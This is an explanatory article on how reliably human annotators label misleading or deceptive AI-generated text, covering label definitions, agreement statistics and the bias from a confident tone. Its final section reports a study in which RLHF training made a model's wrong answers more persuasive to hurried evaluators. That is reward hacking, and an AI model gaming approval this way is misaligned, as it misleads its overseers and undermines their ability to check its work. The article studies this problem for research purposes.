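# The reliability of human labels for deceptive or misleading AI-generated text

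## What annotators are asked to judge, and how a label can be wrong

Companies and researchers who build AI systems pay people to label machine-written text as accurate or inaccurate, honest or deceptive. They use the labels to train language models (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text), to test them before release and to monitor them afterwards. The people who label the text are called annotators, though papers also call them raters, evaluators or judges. Some of their mistakes are slips. Others recur whenever a text has a certain feature, such as a confident tone, and these are harder to find and correct. Researchers can count either kind only after they decide what the annotator was judging and what the right label would have been.

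### Four questions about one answer

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether a standing desk helps with back pain and receives this (invented) answer:

> Yes. A 2021 trial with 1,840 office workers found that standing desks reduced lower back pain by 32% within eight weeks, so a standing desk is a sensible first step.

Suppose also that nobody ever ran the trial. People have accepted answers that rely on invented evidence like this. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a study of a common training method, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) show a language model defending a wrong answer about open-access journals with fabricated statistics. The annotator approved it and wrote that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

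An annotator labeling the desk answer may be asked any of four questions: whether it is false, whether it misleads, whether the system meant to deceive, and whether a machine wrote it. The desk answer is false, misleading, and machine-written, but perhaps not meant to deceive. Small changes to the case would change some of these judgments and not others.

Annotation guidelines define falsity differently. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowdworkers to mark whether a response was factually incorrect in absolute terms, regardless of what the user's request stated. *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (2026) instead has annotators compare a sentence with a source text and forbids outside knowledge. A statistic missing from the source therefore counts as an error even if it is correct. Leaving out a main fact also counts as an error if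 the omission changes the meaning, so the label partly covers misleadingness as well as falsity.

If the trial did take place and the 32% is right, but the pain came back within six months and the answer leaves that out, no sentence is false and the reader still buys a desk for a bad reason. If instead the trial had 1,480 workers, not the 1,840 stated, and the pain did not return, the answer contains a false number but hardly misleads anyone about desks. *RCMN* (Yi, 2026), a framework and dataset for misleading public statements, defines misleadingness as the gap between the interpretation a message encourages and the one the evidence warrants, regardless of literal truth. Of the 2,052 messages to which the dataset assigns a misleading mechanism, only 330 rest mainly on fabrication or alteration, fewer than on unsupported inference (509), exaggeration (468) or selective omission (361). These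 messages are mostly political and social-media claims that had caught a fact-checker's attention, so the shares may well differ for chatbot answers.

Specialised annotation work also has to deal with statements that mislead by omission. Annotators for *AuditFraudBench* (2026), a test built on corporate fraud cases, label a company's disclosure as misleading if, for example, it credits revenue growth to customer demand and omits that the company booked the revenue early. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses the older word "paltering" for literally true statements intended to mislead, such as one that cites a fund's "strong returns" without mentioning its high risks.

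Whether a text is deceptive depends on the system that produced it as well as on the text itself. Philosophers usually define deception as intentionally causing a false belief, as *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) notes, so misleading someone by accident is not deception. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models lie under pressure. Ren and colleagues ask a model about a fact several times in neutral wording and treat a consistent answer as its belief. They count the model as inaccurate if that belief is false, and as lying if its statement under pressure contradicts the belief. A chatbot that gives the 32% figure however it is questioned would therefore be inaccurate but honest. A chatbot that reports no such trial when asked neutrally, then cites it when prompted to act as a desk salesman, would be lying. Ren and colleagues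 write the intent to mislead into their scenarios and do not check for it separately.

Other authors draw the boundary differently. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, reserve "strategic deception" for systematic attempts to cause a false belief to accomplish some outcome. That excludes hallucination, the confident production of unfounded content, and knowing falsehoods without deceptive intent. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, does not require intent, only that the behaviour induces false beliefs and leads to outcomes aligned with the system's objectives. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) includes technically true but misleading outputs, whereas Ren and colleagues count only explicit falsehoods. The desk answer with the missing relapse could therefore be deceptive under the 2026 paper's definition without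 being a lie under Ren and colleagues' definition.

Labels also depend on how doubtful cases are treated. Under the rubric in *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026), an ordinary error is not deceptive, and a response is labelled non-deceptive when there is insufficient evidence of deliberate misrepresentation. An annotator who sees only the finished answer will rarely have such evidence.

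Annotators may also be asked whether a human or a machine wrote a text, which studies often combine with the question of whether it is true. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) object in *Can Humans Tell?* that a machine's paraphrase of a true story is not misinformation, though a single real-or-fake question counts it as such. Their platform has separate sliders for "human or machine" and "legitimate or fake". Their argument is sounder than their data, because the reported figures are inconsistent. The paper reports 2,318 judgements from 1,054 participants who each rated at least five news fragments, which would require at least 5,270 judgements.

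Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Interrupting the Chain*, give results from the same platform for 504 participants and 2,438 judgements:

| AI-written news fragments | Authorship judged correctly | Truth judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| True | 44.6% | 65.8% |
| Fake | 58.6% | 75.1% |

In both rows, participants were better at judging whether a fragment was true than whether a machine had written it. They also attributed the fake fragments to a machine more often than the true ones, although machines had written both. Suspecting that a fragment was false may have influenced their guess about who wrote it, or the fake fragments may have read differently.

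*Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* summarises an earlier experiment in which Spitale and colleagues asked 697 people whether tweets were true and whether a person or an AI had written them. The participants could not tell tweets by GPT-3, an early large language model, from those of real users, but they recognised falsehood slightly better in the human tweets (a score of 0.92 against 0.89). A guess about authorship is therefore a poor substitute for a judgement of truth, and a dataset of "fake" labels is of little use unless its users know which question the annotators were answering.

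### Where gold labels come from

Researchers can call a label wrong only by comparing it with a better one, the gold label, which they take as correct. Every source of gold labels is either expensive or limited in the range of texts it can cover.

Wen and colleagues describe untimed experts as the typical standard for labels, but too expensive for training or evaluation at scale. Three to five people with no time limit produced the answer key for each of their reading-comprehension questions, whereas the annotators in their own experiment had three minutes. Ordinary readers were faster still in *Interrupting the Chain*, taking a median of 34 seconds per judgement.

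Automatic tests can replace the experts for computer programs, but nobody can write such tests for advice about desks. The programming problems in the same experiment have 34 tests each on average, and a program counts as correct if it passes all of them. Running the tests takes almost no effort, but somebody has to write them first, and a program can pass with a bug that none of them checks for.

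Researchers can also set the label in advance by picking a false fact and having a model write a text around it. This is inexpensive and works for almost any subject, provided the model follows the instructions. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) includes a human audit of 385 claims made this way. Annotators found 292 of them (75.8%) faithful to the intended false fact and reached no majority on 33. For the other 60, about one in six of all the claims, the majority judged that the text had not preserved the intended falsehood. A label naming the planted error would be wrong for those texts, though they may still be false.

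Labels can also draw on professional investigations. Yi starts from published fact-checks. The language model GPT-5.6 Sol extracts the evidence, and a model proposes initial labels. Human annotators then verify the labels, and an adjudicator settles disputed cases. Of 2,216 messages, 774 received a second check and 323 a third. The annotators see a proposed label before they decide, which may well bias them towards it. Yi also concedes that a label for how readers will understand a message remains partly interpretive. *AuditFraudBench* relies on evidence from enforcement cases, which is strong but exists only where a regulator has acted.

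Researchers often label a sample themselves. Hosking and colleagues did so for 300 examples of each error type. They put "expert" in quotation marks and describe the result as not strictly unbiased, which is fair because they knew what they were testing.

### Counting the mistakes

In a hypothetical example, an annotator accepts or rejects each of 200 texts, 100 with gold labels of "sound" and 100 of "misleading".

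| Gold label | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Misleading | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The annotator's accuracy is the share of correct decisions, (90 + 60) / 200 = 75%. The false acceptance rate is the share of misleading texts that the annotator accepts, 40 / 100 = 40%. Some papers call it the false positive rate, because they treat "correct" as the positive verdict.

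Annotators with the same accuracy can differ in how often they accept misleading texts. A stricter annotator who accepts 75 of the sound texts and 25 of the misleading ones also scores 75%, but has a false acceptance rate of 25% rather than 40%. Accuracy also depends on the mix of texts. If only 10 of the 200 texts are misleading, the first annotator, at the same error rates, judges 171 sound and 6 misleading texts correctly. Accuracy rises to 88.5%, although the annotator still accepts 40% of the misleading texts. Misleading text is presumably a minority of what most annotators see, so high accuracy alone is weak evidence that they catch it.

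Real rates are in this region. Wen and colleagues measured them on a question-answering model before any training on human approval. Annotators accepted 41.0% of its wrong answers in one of two set-ups and 46.7% in the other. A different group, given ten minutes per program, accepted 29.6% of wrong programs. The annotators gave their confidence in steps of 25 points, and only values above 50% counted as acceptance, so an undecided annotator counted as rejecting the text. A laxer cut-off could only have raised the rates.

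An error rate can include two kinds of error. The first is random error, which has nothing to do with the content of the text, as when an annotator skips a line or clicks the wrong button. Random errors tend to cancel out when several annotators label the same text. If five annotators each mislabel a fifth of the texts, independently of one another, their majority label is wrong on only about 6%.

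A systematic error is one that recurs on texts with a certain feature. For example, Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers missed more factual errors when a response stated its claims assertively. Adding annotators with the same tendency would only reinforce the wrong label.

It is not always obvious which sort one is dealing with. Tiredness sounds like a source of random slips, but Loth and colleagues report that after about 30 items participants increasingly defaulted to "fake", which is a lean in one direction. (The doubts about that paper's counts apply here as well.)

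### What agreement between annotators can show

Gold labels are scarce, so many studies report how far annotators agree with one another. Raw agreement is too generous, because two people who both accept nearly everything will agree most of the time without reading. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha is calculated from disagreements and can be used with any number of annotators and with missing labels. Gwet's AC1 estimates chance agreement differently, so it is more stable when nearly all texts get the same label.

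The annotator in the table accepts 130 of the 200 texts, or 65%. If a second annotator has the same totals, chance agreement is 0.65 × 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.35 = 0.545. If both also make exactly the same mistakes, observed agreement is 1 and kappa is (1 − 0.545) / (1 − 0.545) = 1, a perfect score, even though both accepted the same 40 misleading texts.

Suppose instead that their mistakes are independent. They then agree on 82% of the sound texts and 52% of the misleading ones, or 67% overall, and kappa drops to (0.67 − 0.545) / 0.455, or about 0.27. Each annotator is as accurate as before, but the pair with the lower kappa is more useful because their disagreements show which texts to review.

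High agreement between annotators does not show that their labels are right. Hosking and colleagues report AC1 values from 0.64 for factual errors to 0.94 for refusals to answer, which they call good agreement, yet their crowdworkers underestimated the rate of factual errors compared with the researchers' own labels. Liang and colleagues had people label paltering, vague qualifiers and similar faults, and got an alpha between 0.03 and 0.18, which is close to chance and a sign that the labels are unsettled. AC1 and alpha are not directly comparable, but a gap this large probably means that people share an idea of what a refusal is but not of what counts as misleading.

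### From labels to a training signal

Developers use labels to train models as well as to grade them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs or choose the better of two, and developers use these judgements to train a separate reward model that gives higher scores to the kind of text people approved. The language model then writes new outputs, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Wen and colleagues distinguish the oracle reward (whether the output is really correct), the human reward (whether a person short of time approves it) and the proxy reward (what the reward model predicts). Developers want the oracle reward, but they collect the human reward and optimise the proxy. The reward model isn't trained on the gold label, so a mistaken approval affects it in the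 same way as a correct one. For example, an annotator who approves the desk answer helps to raise the score of other answers that cite a trial and a precise percentage. How much harm such mistakes do depends largely on whether they are random or systematic.

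## How fluent and confident wording changes annotators' judgements

Wording is a likely source of systematic error because annotators can see at a glance that a sentence is grammatical, but have to search to check a statistic. Clark, August and colleagues (2021) argue in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* that the problem grows as language models improve. The errors that good models still make are mostly in content, which takes careful reading to check, and crowdworkers often have a reason to read fast.

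### Guessing who wrote a text

Clark and colleagues studied how people read by asking them whether a person or a machine had written a passage. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, 780 people without special training each read five passages, some written by people and some by either GPT-2 or its much larger successor, GPT-3. Both models are long out of date. The passages were stories, local news articles or recipes, cut off soon after a hundred words. Readers rated each one on a four-point scale from "definitely human-written" to "definitely machine-generated" and explained their answer.

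Readers trying to tell human-written text from AI-generated text were right 57.9% of the time with GPT-2 and 49.9% with GPT-3, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy fell most for stories, from 62% to 48%. Readers' confidence hardly changed, and about half their answers were "definitely" with either model. With GPT-3, they answered "human" about two-thirds of the time, although each text was equally likely to be human-written or AI-generated.

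Clark and colleagues sorted the reasons readers gave in 150 of the GPT-3 responses. Form (spelling, grammar, style, tone) accounted for 47% of the reasons and content for 25%. The rest concerned what readers thought machines could do, such as "Usually AI has terrible grammer". Readers also drew opposite conclusions from the same feature. Some took spelling mistakes as evidence that a person wrote the text, while others took them as evidence of a machine. Agreement between readers was close to chance, with a Krippendorff's alpha near zero.

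Quick training made little difference. Clark and colleagues recruited 1,170 new people and gave them one of three introductions to the GPT-3 task:

| Training | What readers received | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | The task alone | 50% |
| Instructions | Advice that repetition and factual mistakes are useful clues, and that grammar, spelling and style can mislead | 52% |
| Examples | Three practice texts, each followed by the answer and an explanation | 55% |
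| Comparison | The same practice texts, each beside one from the opposite source | 53% |

Only the practice examples produced a statistically significant gain in accuracy overall, and the gain was not significant for stories, news or recipes separately. The examples shifted people's attention towards content, which rose from 25% to 50% of the reasons they gave, but accuracy rose by only about five points.

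Some people are far better at identifying machine-written text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid nine freelancers to label non-fiction articles as human-written or machine-written. Half the articles came from American newspapers and magazines, and half from newer models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-pro, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The four freelancers who did not use language models for writing flagged 56.7% of the machine-written articles as machine-written, but also about half of the human ones, yet they rated their confidence at 4.03 out of 5 on average.

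The other five often used language models for writing. They labeled all 300 articles, in batches of 60, and their majority vote was wrong about one. They received no training and were not told which labels were wrong, and in two of the batches the machine text had been paraphrased or reworked to sound more human. The majority vote hid one annotator's poor results in the last two batches. This annotator caught at least 87% of the machine-written articles in each of the first three batches, but only 17% of those by o1-pro and none of the reworked ones, because they relied too much on informality as a sign of a human author. Russell and colleagues recruited people with backgrounds similar to that of their best early performer, so the result shows that this accuracy is possible but is little evidence of how common the skill is.

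Russell and colleagues' experts were skilled at recognising AI-generated text, but that skill would not necessarily help them spot a false claim. They most often cited words that models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial", followed by formulaic structures such as vaguely optimistic conclusions. Neither kind of clue depends on whether a claim is true, and the study did not ask the experts whether the articles were true. The skill also adds nothing when annotators label only chatbot answers, because they already know a chatbot wrote them.

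Clark and colleagues listed factual mistakes as a clue to machine authorship, but readers can use that clue only if they notice the mistake. The study's evidence about what readers attend to is more relevant here, because a reader who judges form will miss errors of content whatever question they are asked. However, that evidence consists of the reasons people gave for their own verdicts, and people do not always know why they reached them. A firmer test would be to change the wording and see whether the labels change too.

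### What an overall quality score reflects

Hosking and colleagues ran such a test after first measuring how much each of ten types of error lowers an overall quality score. The types were harmful content, poor grammar or spelling, acting as if the chatbot were a person, repetition, refusal of a reasonable request, wrong format, irrelevance, factual error, inconsistency with the request and self-contradiction. The 900 outputs were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers, written by four language models or taken from human-written references. One group of crowdworkers marked whether each type of error was present in each output. A different group scored the same outputs from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important.

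The researchers then fitted a Lasso regression, which predicts the quality score from the errors and drops any error that adds little to the prediction. Each remaining error's weight is the number of points an output is expected to lose when that error is present. Of the six types that remained, refusal had the largest weight, while factual error and inconsistency had much smaller ones. The regression dropped the four rarest types, so it gives little evidence of how much people mind them.

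People who scored quality may have noticed factual errors and forgiven them, or they may have missed them. Either could explain the low weight of factual errors in the regression, which cannot separate the two. Crowdworkers also supplied the error labels, so the regression leaves out any error that everyone overlooked. They marked factual errors in 8.3% of the human-written references but in only 4.2% to 6.9% of the models' outputs, depending on the model. The references may have been less accurate, or the models' errors may have been harder to notice.

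Hosking and colleagues also planted mismatched outputs, which they call distractors. An annotator might see a request for a sloe gin recipe with one answer to it and one that the same model had written for a different request. Annotators correctly rated the distractor as less relevant more than 97% of the time. But they also marked distractors more often for factual errors and self-contradiction, even though answering the wrong request doesn't make an output's facts less accurate. They did not mark distractors down for repetition, refusal or formatting, so they could judge some criteria separately.

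The researchers suspect that annotators form a first impression and then expect errors in an answer they already think is bad. The same habit would lead them to expect few errors in an answer that makes a good impression, which is the greater danger with misleading text. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) describe similar confusion among evaluators who tested several chatbots over three rounds. The evaluators often failed to distinguish between correctness, relevance, bias, groundedness and consistency, and they relied more on surface cues as the tasks became denser. The tasks and the scoring forms both changed between rounds, so denser tasks may not be the only cause.

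Lack of time probably contributed to the missed errors. Hosking and colleagues told annotators to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. They paid £0.60 for each pair of responses in the error task, and median pay was more than £13 an hour. At that rate, an annotator spent under three minutes reading two responses and checking both for every error on the list.

First going through the error list also changed how annotators scored quality. Their scores correlated more closely with almost every type of error than did the scores of people who had never seen the list. Hosking and colleagues call this priming, though part of the difference may come from people keeping their own answers consistent.

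### The same models in a confident and a cautious tone

To test the effect of wording, Hosking and colleagues placed a hidden instruction before each request. One version told the model to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and another "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way". A third asked for complex, technical language, and a fourth for short, simple words. Together with a baseline that had no such instruction, these versions produced 1,500 new outputs. Annotators saw only the responses. A separate group confirmed that the instructions had changed the tone as intended, but this group also tended to rate simpler responses as less assertive.

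Changing the tone might also change the real number of errors. The researchers therefore used their own labels, on 300 examples of each error type, as the gold standard, although they knew the hypothesis. The table gives the share of responses in which each group found a factual error, leaving out refusals:

| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 4.3% | 20.3% |
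| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers missed most factual errors in nearly every setting, and they missed more of them in assertive text. They found about a third as many errors in assertive responses as in cautious ones, whereas the authors found about twice as many in the assertive ones. A developer who relied on the crowdworkers' labels would conclude that the assertive style was more accurate, although it was less accurate by the authors' labels.

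The table also gives a rough estimate of how often crowdworkers accepted factually wrong responses. If every error they marked was real and the authors' sample was typical, they accepted at least 43% of these responses in the cautious setting, 79% at baseline and 91% in the assertive setting. For the earlier 900 outputs, Hosking and colleagues combined four annotators' verdicts on each into one label. If they did the same here, as their description of a similar set-up suggests, these errors remained after a vote.

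Complex, technical language did not seem to hide factual errors the way a confident tone did. Crowdworkers found errors about equally often in simple and complex responses. The researchers found somewhat fewer in the complex ones, so the gap between their rates and the crowdworkers' was slightly smaller there.

The pattern for assertiveness also appears in errors that annotators could find without looking anything up, such as inconsistency between the response and the request on the screen. In assertive responses, the authors found inconsistency in 19.3% of cases and crowdworkers in 2.6%. In cautious responses, the figures were 14.6% and 8.5%. Repetition is even easier to check, yet the authors found it in 10.5% of assertive responses and crowdworkers in 1.2%, compared with 4.2% and 2.3% of cautious ones. A confident tone may therefore make people less critical readers in general, as well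 as more willing to believe a claim. Complex language had a similar effect on the detection of repetition, but not of factual errors.

If the experiment's 300 examples were divided evenly among the five settings, each percentage is based on at most 60 texts. The difference between 12.5% and 24.6% would then be roughly 6 flawed texts against 14, which could be chance. The crowdworkers' fall from 7.1% to 2.2% is based on many more outputs.

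The hidden instructions changed the content of the responses as well as their tone. Cautious responses tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong, and the models refused 24% of requests in the cautious setting, compared with 3.5% at baseline. The comparison with the authors' labels corrects for some of these differences, but a cleaner experiment would present the same false claim in two tones.

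Annotators also gave higher quality scores to assertive responses. Quality had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness, compared with 0.53 with complexity. It is unclear which caused which, particularly as annotators were asked how "assertive and persuasive" a response was, and a good answer may well be persuasive because it is good. Hosking and colleagues also cite a study of programming questions by Kabir and others, in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors.

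### Why easy or confident text might seem true

Psychologists have long studied processing fluency, the ease with which a person takes in information. People seem to treat that ease as a sign of truth, though it can have causes unrelated to content. In *Metacognitive experiences as information*, Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues (2021) mention the contrast between print and background, the legibility of fonts and handwriting, the clarity of a recording and the familiarity of a speaker's accent.

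In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against a white background. People judged the easy-to-read statements true more often than chance, and the hard-to-read ones true at chance level. A later paper, *Processing of veracity cues*, says that people in the experiment saw each statement only once and that the effect did not depend on whether the statement was true.

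The effect was small, at 13% of a standard deviation (d = 0.13). Repeating a statement has a stronger effect on belief, with d = 0.49 in a 2010 meta-analysis of 70 studies by Dechêne and collaborators. Repetition could affect annotators too, since someone who labels many answers from one model may see the same false claim several times.

Newer evidence casts doubt on whether high colour contrast makes statements seem more true. *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments* (Aktepe and Heck, 2025) reports two online experiments, one of them preregistered. Participants read high-contrast statements faster, so the contrast did make reading easier, but they were no more likely to judge them true. When Aktepe and Heck combined their results with published ones, they concluded that the effect may be less robust than psychologists had thought.

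People can also learn to interpret ease of processing differently. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016) taught participants to associate easy processing with falsehood. The usual link between ease and truth was harder to reverse when the ease came from repetition than when it came from colour contrast.

These experiments used short statements, and a well-organised chatbot answer is easy to read for different reasons than black print on white paper. The theory also fits the results on tone poorly. If it were right, crowdworkers would have suspected more errors in complex language, because it is harder to process, but they marked about as many as in simple language. It is also not obvious that an assertive response is easier to read than a cautious one.

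Hosking and colleagues offer a different explanation, drawn from sociolinguistics, that people judge a speaker's intelligence and trustworthiness by their style of speech. This can be reasonable between people, because someone who is unsure will often sound unsure, but it is less reasonable with language models, which can adopt either tone on request, as they did when given the hidden instructions. This explanation fits the findings on assertiveness better than processing fluency does, although on its own it would also predict more trust in technical language, which crowdworkers did not clearly show.

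### Advice that people like and advice that helps

The style of an assistant's advice can also affect how sure people feel. In *It Matters How You Say It* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026), 98 people judged 40 factual claims as true or false. Participants first answered alone and stated their confidence. They could then request advice, which they did in 77% of cases, and revise their answer and confidence. The researchers wrote the advice by hand in eight styles, based on Wikipedia evidence.

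The direct style of advice stated the relevant evidence, another went through the reasoning step by step, and a third used probing questions. Some styles were deliberately misleading. For the claim that Martin Van Buren was the tenth American president, the undistorted evidence was that he was the eighth. The distorted advice left out this deciding fact and included only the accurate statement that he had been president from 1837 to 1841.

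Average accuracy rose from 56% before advice to 72% after it, with a statistically significant gain for five of the eight styles. Confidence rose for all eight. Probing questions, for example, left people more confident but no more accurate. Participants' favourite was a style that surrounded the evidence with plausible but tangential detail, and it produced no significant gain in accuracy. They ranked the direct style in the middle, although it was among the two most helpful. (The paper is inconsistent about whether direct or step-by-step advice helped more.)

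The experiment is weak evidence about which style is best. Of the 40 claims, 26 were false, so a participant who answered "false" every time would have scored 65%, compared with the 56% people scored unaided. Advice could therefore raise accuracy just by making people suspicious. Each style also had its own five claims, so a style may have done well because its claims were easier to judge. The misleading styles changed the information as well as the wording, as the Van Buren example shows.

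The finding about confidence has more support from other work. Readers in Clark and colleagues' study said "definitely" about half the time, but their accuracy was at chance level. The inexperienced freelancers in Russell and colleagues' study were highly confident but did barely better than chance. Developers who keep only the labels annotators feel sure about may therefore keep many of the wrong ones.

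### Style in public preference votes

Style is also related to how people vote outside experiments. On websites called arenas, users put a question to two anonymous models, compare the answers and vote for the better one. The operators use these votes to rank the models. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed 137,293 French-language votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. The analysis excluded ties and measured only the text visible when the user voted.

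They used a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates the strength of each competitor from wins and losses, and added terms for style:

P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + Σ γ_f Δ_f)

Here β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two models, and Δ_f is the difference between their answers in a feature f, such as the amount of bold text. γ_f measures how strongly that difference is associated with winning, and σ converts the total into a probability. Because each model has its own β, bold text does not look effective just because a model that often wins uses a lot of it.

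When formatting, length and language were analysed together, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11.0% higher odds of winning. Between two equally strong models, that difference raises the chance of a win from 50% to about 52.6%. More varied vocabulary was associated with 16.8% higher odds, and greater length with 8.3%. These effects are modest for a single vote but matter more in a ranking. Adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places, and adjusting for formatting alone moved one Mistral model from 3rd to 24th.

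The relation with bold text was much weaker when users had exchanged several messages with the models before voting. The table shows the change in the odds of winning for a difference of one standard deviation:

| Feature | Vote after one message | Vote after several messages |
|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +15.8% | +3.1% |
| Headings | +8.6% | +3.5% |
| Length | +10.9% | +7.7% |
| Varied vocabulary | +16.2% | +13.7% |

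Only the differences for bold text and headings were statistically significant. People may rely less on layout once they have read more, but the figures do not establish this, because users choose whether to continue a conversation, and those who do may have different questions or habits.

It is also unclear how much of the preference for style is a mistake. Headings and bold text can help a reader find the answer, and better models may organise their answers better. If formatting only distorted the votes, removing its influence should bring the ranking closer to independent tests of ability. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings before and after this adjustment with seven such tests. The adjustment slightly lowered the correlation with every test, for example from 0.717 to 0.703 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of model ability, but none of the seven differences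 was statistically significant. In 2024, Li and others had adjusted the ranking of LMArena, another arena, for length and formatting, and they also could not tell whether style was a bias or a sign of quality.

The votes have no gold labels, so they cannot show how often people preferred a false answer because it looked better. They do show that presentation also sways people who are not paid crowdworkers. Votes were positively related to bold text in all 14 subjects that Zilinskas and colleagues examined, and the estimates were highest for politics, law and health, where a misleading answer can do serious harm. The margins of error are wide for the smaller subjects, so this ranking may be unreliable.

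The relative importance of length and formatting depends on which other variables the analysis includes. *WorldPM* (2025), a study of models that predict human preferences, found that length mattered more than formatting. In the French votes, length also had the largest coefficient when Zilinskas and colleagues analysed it with formatting alone, but that coefficient shrank once they included measures of language that overlap with length.

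Training can amplify such preferences. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which presents a set of human preference labels, researchers trained a language model with a reward model built from the English-language part of the data. The model's answers became much longer, well beyond the length of those the reward model had learned from, and gained headings, bold text and list items. The researchers suspect this happened because the English labels favoured longer answers. A model trained with a multilingual reward model wrote slightly shorter answers than it had before this training.

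## When training on approval makes wrong answers more convincing

If annotators prefer long answers, training on their labels tends to produce long answers. Wen and colleagues tested whether training on approval also makes a model's wrong answers harder to catch. They had people check a language model's answers before and after such training. The model hardly became more accurate, but people accepted many more of its mistakes. The study appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, and other papers often cite it as evidence that ordinary training can make models misleading. Researchers who later examined its code found faults that weaken this conclusion, though they did not repeat the part with human annotators.

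### How a flawed reward could mislead people

Training raises the proxy reward, but it may not raise the oracle reward (whether the answer is correct) or the human reward (whether a hurried person approves of it). Researchers call it reward hacking when a model scores higher on the proxy reward without getting better at the intended task.

Reward hacking is often easy to see. Wen and colleagues mention a summarising model trained on ROUGE, a score for word overlap with a reference summary. Its summaries scored well but were barely readable, so anyone who looked at them could reject them. The danger is greater when human evaluators' ratings rise along with the training score, because the evaluators then also believe that the model has improved.

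Wen and colleagues expected training on approval to make wrong answers more convincing because developers derive the proxy from human judgements, so rhetoric that sways annotators should also earn high scores. But the language model is trained only on the proxy's scores, not on the verdicts of the people who later check its work, so only an experiment with people can show whether what it learns also persuades them.

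### The tasks, the models and the annotators

The first task used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers reduced the four answer choices to two, the correct one and the most popular wrong one, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. In the second task, the model had to write a Python program to solve a programming problem from the APPS dataset.

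Wen and colleagues first trained Llama-2-7B to imitate existing answers and arguments, and DeepSeek-Coder-7B to imitate correct programs. They then used PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, to raise the proxy reward. Both models were small even for 2024, with about seven billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models as proxies for human approval. One was task-specific and trained on people's verdicts on answers and arguments from an earlier study of AI debate, while the other was general and trained on users' votes on the website Chatbot Arena. For programming, the researchers had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This rule imitated annotators in a pilot study, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

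The researchers hired 45 freelancers to check answers and kept 35 after a practice round, dismissing mainly those who were very inaccurate or agreed blindly with the model. To check programs, they hired 20 people, mostly students of computer science or electronic engineering, and kept 10, dismissing those who wrote careless tests or submitted evaluations that looked like ChatGPT's work. The remaining annotators were therefore probably better than an unscreened crowd.

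Annotators had three minutes to judge an answer, and could read the passage as they did so, or ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own tests. They did not know whether an output came from before or after training, and nobody saw the same question twice.

A verdict on an answer earned $3 if it was correct and $1.50 if not. The pay for programs also depended on the confidence an annotator stated:

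| Verdict on a program | Pay if correct | Pay if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100% confident | $9 | $1 |
| 75% confident | $4 | $2 |
| Unsure | $2 | $2 |

This rule can pay annotators more for overstating their confidence than for reporting it truthfully, so it is not a proper scoring rule. An annotator who thinks a program is equally likely to be right or wrong can expect to earn $5 by claiming certainty, $3 by giving a tentative verdict and $2 by answering "unsure". Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage "unsure" answers, and they warn against reading the stated confidence as a probability. The rule is less of a problem when comparing models, because annotators still earned more for correct verdicts and the rates were the same before and after training.

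### What changed after training

Approval rose in all three set-ups, while correctness barely increased. Annotators also accepted far more of the wrong outputs.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Annotators' error rate | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
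| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

False acceptance rose by 24.1, 23.5 and 18.3 percentage points. The 24.1-point rise, from 41.0% to 65.1%, is a relative increase of 59%.

With the task-specific reward, annotators were wrong more often than if they had guessed at random between the two answers. Approval rose by only 6 points, much less than false acceptance. If about half of the answers were wrong, as seems likely, annotators must also have approved fewer of the correct ones. A developer who tracked only approval would have seen a modest improvement and missed that annotators had become less accurate.

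The researchers measured false acceptance on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so that an easier set of mistakes could not explain the change. Judging from the sampling, each comparison used about 100 such questions. With that many questions, rises of this size are unlikely to be due to chance, but the exact rates are uncertain by several percentage points.

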